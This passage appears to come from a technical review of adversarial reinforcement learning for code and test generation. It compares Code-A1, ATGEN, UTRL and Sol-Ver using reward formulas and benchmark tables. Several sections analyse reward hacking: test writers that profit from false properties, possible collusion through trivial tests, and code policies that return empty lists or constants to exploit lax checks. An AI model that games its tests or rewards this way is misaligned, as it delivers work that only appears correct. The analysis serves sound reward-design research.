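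2. The test model sees the question and one of the programs, and writes suites of five tests for it, each with an input and an expected output.
3. The system runs each test's input on a reference solution. If the expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the right one. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error.
4. The program runs against the resulting tests and against a "Mistake Book", which stores tests that earlier programs for that question failed.

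The code model's reward is its pass rate, averaged over the new tests and the stored ones. The test model's reward is:

R = αV + (1 − α)A, where A = (H − N + 1)/2

V is the share of its tests that were valid as written, H is the program's pass rate on the stored tests, and N is its pass rate on the new ones. A is therefore high when the new tests are harder than the stored ones. If there are no stored tests, A is 1 − N. α was 0.5 in the main runs.

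Suppose the program drops repeated factors and the Mistake Book is empty. Correct tests on 7, 10, 15, 21 and 30 all pass, so the test model earns 0.5. With correct tests on 4, 12, 18, 10 and 15, the first three expose the fault and the test model earns 0.8. If the test model picks 4, 8, 9, 12 and 18 but gets every expected output wrong, the system corrects the outputs and the program fails all five tests. V is then 0 and A is 1, so the reward is 0.5.

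The table shows average success rates on three code-writing benchmarks. In the self-play runs, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, but it couldn't see the program when it wrote the tests.

| Model size | Before RL | Fixed tests from the dataset | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

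Code-A1 outperformed self-play at every model size, but by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Its tests were not clearly stronger. In the five-test setting of a separate test-writing benchmark, its test models were more accurate than the self-play models at all three sizes but killed fewer mutants (53.1% compared with 55.6% at 7B).

In one example, the task was to find all the different triplets in a list that add up to a target, and the code model's program sometimes returned the same triplet twice. The program passed the dataset's tests and the tests that the test model wrote before training. After training, the test model wrote tests with lists such as [−2,1,1,1,1], which expose the fault. A property could state the rule as "no triplet appears twice", but it would catch the fault only if the generator produced lists with many repeated values.

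### Whether the second model matters

Code-A1 argues that if separate models write the code and the tests, the test writer can safely read the code. A single model that can read the program may write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Hiding the program from it leads to generic tests instead.

The first half of this argument assumes that the two rewards affect the same decision. If the training system scores test suites only against other test suites, a trivial suite still scores lower than a strong one, whichever model wrote it. Updates for one job could affect the other less directly, but the paper reports no run in which a single model could read its own code, so the collusion remains a prediction.

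The closest evidence suggests that giving the two writers separate weights is not the important factor. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, a single model learned to write tests that broke its own programs. Writing weak tests could not increase the reward for those programs, which came only from trusted tests.

One of Code-A1's comparisons fits this reading. When the 1.5B test model was not shown the program, the code model's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0%, slightly below the 55.9% for a single model writing both code and tests under the same restriction. Separate weights brought no visible benefit unless the test model had access to the code, though the two setups differ in other details and the comparison covers only one model size.

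A designer can give two copies of one base model different incentives, because an update to one leaves the other unchanged. But the copies start with the same knowledge and the same habits of reading a task, so their first attempts are about as independent as two fresh conversations with one model. If the base model tends to misread "prime factors" as "distinct prime factors", both copies start with that tendency. Song found that even models from different companies overlap considerably in the errors they catch.

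Opposed rewards don't correct a misreading that both models share. A test that agrees with the faulty program earns no difficulty reward, but nothing in particular leads a test model with the same misreading to try a different output. In Code-A1, the reference solution corrects such misreadings.

### Why a false property can pay

A test writer rewarded for making programs fail also earns reward when it fails a correct program. Suppose six of ten factorisation programs are correct and four drop repeated factors. Each check draws 100 inputs from 2 to 1,000,000, and the writer's reward is the share of programs the check rejects. The last column shows the reward if rejections count only when a reference solution passes the check.

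| Check | Programs rejected | Reward for rejections | Reward if the reference must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is a list of whole numbers | None | 0 | 0 |
| The three factorisation rules | The four wrong ones | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No number occurs twice | The six correct ones | 0.6 | 0 |
| The first number is 1 | All ten | 1 | 0 |

If the property writer is rewarded only for rejecting programs, both false properties score higher than the full specification. The problem gets worse as the code improves. If nine of the ten programs are correct, "no number occurs twice" scores 0.9 and the three rules score 0.1. That false property also rewards the code writer for dropping repeated factors.

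A policy rewarded for passing its own checks drifts towards properties that accept incorrect programs. If a separate writer is rewarded when programs fail, its properties drift towards rejecting correct ones instead. The writer's reward therefore needs to depend on evidence that its properties are sound, from a source other than the programs the writer is trying to break.

Averaging soundness with difficulty, as Code-A1's formula does, would not stop a writer from raising its reward with an unsound property. Suppose a suite has five sound properties, including the three rules, and a program must satisfy all five. With α at 0.5 and no stored tests, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the writer replaces one of the two spare properties with "the first number is 1", soundness falls to 0.8, but every program fails, so difficulty rises to 1 and the reward rises to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

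Code-A1 avoids this because it repairs each false expected output before any program runs. A false property can't be repaired this way, because the reference solution can show that "no number occurs twice" fails for 12 but can't supply the property the writer should have stated. The system has to discard the property or give the whole suite no reward.

Code-A1 also tested the extremes of α on its 1.5B model. At α = 1, which rewards only validity, the test model settled on trivial tests. At α = 0, which rewards only difficulty, training became unstable and the test model ended up much worse at writing tests that were both correct and discriminating. The reference was still repairing the test model's outputs, so this damage came from the lack of any incentive to get them right.

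Without a reference, the available filters are weak. *ACE* (2026), which trains a solver and an adversary over several rounds, removes any test that every candidate program fails, because such tests tend to have invalid inputs. In the factorisation example, that filter would remove "the first number is 1" but keep "no number occurs twice", because the four faulty programs pass it.

### Making the opponent harder to beat

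*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3B or 7B version of Qwen2.5 to write tests. The model sees a problem and a faulty program and writes one input with its expected output. It earns equally weighted rewards for giving a correct output, exposing the fault, and following the format. The reward for exposing the fault depends on the output being correct, so the model gains nothing by making the program fail an incorrect test.

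The opponent is GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't learn. When the test writer beats a program, the system samples more programs from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the latest test but fails the problem's trusted tests. The researchers avoided asking for deliberately broken code because artificial bugs might teach the test writer to detect the wrong things.

The table shows results on 911 faulty programs. A test succeeds if its expected output is correct and it exposes the fault.

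| Test writer | Correct outputs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGEN, 7B, fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGEN, 7B, harder programs added | 74.4% | 37.0% |

UTGen, the method in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), trains a model by imitation, using expected outputs from reference code. ATGEN had most of its advantage over UTGen even with a fixed set of faulty programs, and the adaptive opponent added 3 percentage points.

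In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded any input that made the faulty program go wrong, whether or not the test writer knew the right answer. Under this reward, 62.6% of the test writer's inputs exposed the fault, compared with 47.1% under the usual reward. But correct expected outputs fell from 65.6% to 44.7%, and successful tests stayed at about 30%. Inputs that break programs tend to be those whose answers are hard to work out. Checking a property doesn't require knowing the answer, so a property writer could in principle use those inputs without this difficulty, as long as its property holds on them too.

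In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) present UTRL, a system that alternates between training a test writer and a code writer. The test writer works from the task description and, as Masud and colleagues summarise it, receives one reward for valid tests and a discrimination reward for exposing faults in programs sampled from the code writer. The code writer is rewarded for passing the tests.

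Lee and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, and that the code writer matched one trained with trusted tests. They say the method, UTRL, needs no human-written tests, only tasks paired with code. It still depends on that code, and the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* lists it among the methods that rely on reference programs.

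All three systems with opposed rewards therefore rely on reference code. Where such code exists, properties help mainly on tasks with several right answers, because a correct program's output may differ from the reference's.

### When agreement selects the training data

Sol-Ver uses no reference and has one model write both the programs and the tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B invent about 103,000 programming problems, then write several programs and a set of tests for each. If at least one program passed all the tests, the system treated both the program and the tests as correct. It trained the model to imitate them, and then to prefer them to the alternatives it had rejected. The researchers repeated this for three rounds.

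A shared misreading also counts as agreement. If the program and the test both give [2,3] for 12, both become training examples. Any program that returns [2,2,3] then counts as a rejected solution, and if the model also generated a test expecting [2,2,3], that becomes a rejected test. Training would push the model away from the right answer both when it writes programs and when it writes tests.

Agreement also favours easy tests. Lin and colleagues noticed that if every test expects "True", a program can pass by always returning it, so they selected tests with varied expected outputs. They also chose inputs that together cover as much of the program's code as possible, and took the most common answer from several attempts as the expected output.

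With these precautions, the method worked. Over the course of training, the success rate rose from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP. The accuracy of the model's expected outputs on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.1% to 41.5%. The tests also became slightly stricter, as the share of known wrong programs that passed them fell from 20.8% to 18.6% on LiveCodeBench and from 12.8% to 9.6% on MBPP.

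This is evidence against the idea that training on agreement must quickly weaken the checks. But three rounds of selecting examples optimize against the tests much less than hundreds of steps of direct reward do. Only 45% of the problems produced an agreeing pair in the first round, and no outside check measured how many of those pairs were correct. When the researchers also accepted programs that passed only some of the tests, the training data doubled but the success rate on MBPP fell from 40.8% to 36.0%.

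### A frozen property writer

Freezing the property writer keeps it from learning to write lenient properties or to reject all code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* gives a related reason for writing its input generators with a model that hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning: a later version might already have collapsed into a narrow pattern that earned reward.

The code writer can still learn to exploit the frozen writer's frequent omissions. Suppose the frozen writer leaves out the product rule 10% of the time. A program that returns an empty list passes those lax checks, so it earns 0.1 on average. If the policy can factorise correctly only 5% of the time, and its failed attempts fail even the lax checks, trying to factorise earns 0.05 on average. Training then favours the empty list. If the frozen writer always leaves out the rule on a particular task, the empty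 list earns the full reward on that task. Tan's policy exploited a fixed specification in the same way when it learned to return 0 for the cowbell task.

A writer trained with opposed rewards and a soundness check would add the product rule once empty lists became common, because doing so would increase its reward. The frozen writer keeps omitting the rule, so the designer has to notice the problem and intervene, for instance by updating the writer between runs or by giving the policy checks from several writers.

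In short experiments, adapting the tests during training has made little difference. Code-A1 trained a new code model on a fixed suite of tests written by its trained 1.5B test model. The new model reached 56.8%, compared with 57.0% for the code model trained against the adapting test model and 55.4% with tests from the untrained test model. Li, Dai and colleagues also used their trained test writer to reward a 3B code model, which did better than with rewards from UTGen or untrained Qwen. These results agree with those of CURE, where a frozen tester was about as useful as labelled tests over 150 steps. A longer run would give the code writer more time to find gaps.

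### What has been tried with properties

| System | What the check writer produces | Does it see the program? | What decides that a check is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Inputs and expected outputs | Yes | Reference solution |
| ATGEN | One input and expected output | Yes | Reference solution |
| UTRL | Unit tests | No | Reference solution |
| Sol-Ver | Inputs and expected outputs | Only to choose inputs | Agreement with a program |

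All four use example-based tests, and Code-A1 notes that its format excludes property-based testing. Work with properties has so far separated the writers in simpler ways. Property-Generated Solver uses one agent to write the code and another to write the properties, but trains neither. HarnessLLM trains a model to write input generators and checking code, but for programs that come from elsewhere. Kadam trains a code writer against properties that a fixed procedure derives from a library's source code. Its reward also includes a bonus for programs whose outputs match others in the same group, which could reintroduce shared errors because programs that make the same mistake also get the bonus. No published run appears to train a code writer and a property writer against each other.

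Because a sound property stays sound on every valid input, a designer could have separate writers produce the property and the inputs, which example-based tests don't allow. The property writer would work from the task description alone and would not earn reward for failures. The input writer would read the program and earn reward whenever it found a valid input that violated the property. It would write no expected outputs, so it couldn't earn reward from a false one. For factorisation, the system can screen out invalid inputs by checking that each is a whole number from 2 to 1,000,000. After reading a program that tests d² < N, the input writer could immediately try 9 or 25, which random draws usually miss.

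If the property were false, this writer would quickly find inputs on which correct programs fail it, so someone would still have to establish first that the property is sound. This writer might also favour inputs that every program fails, such as numbers large enough to cause a timeout, and the code writer would learn nothing from them.

Code-A1 includes a rough version of this arrangement, with a reference solution in place of the property. When the 1.5B test model wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every expected output, the code model averaged 56.6%, compared with 57.0% under the full method.
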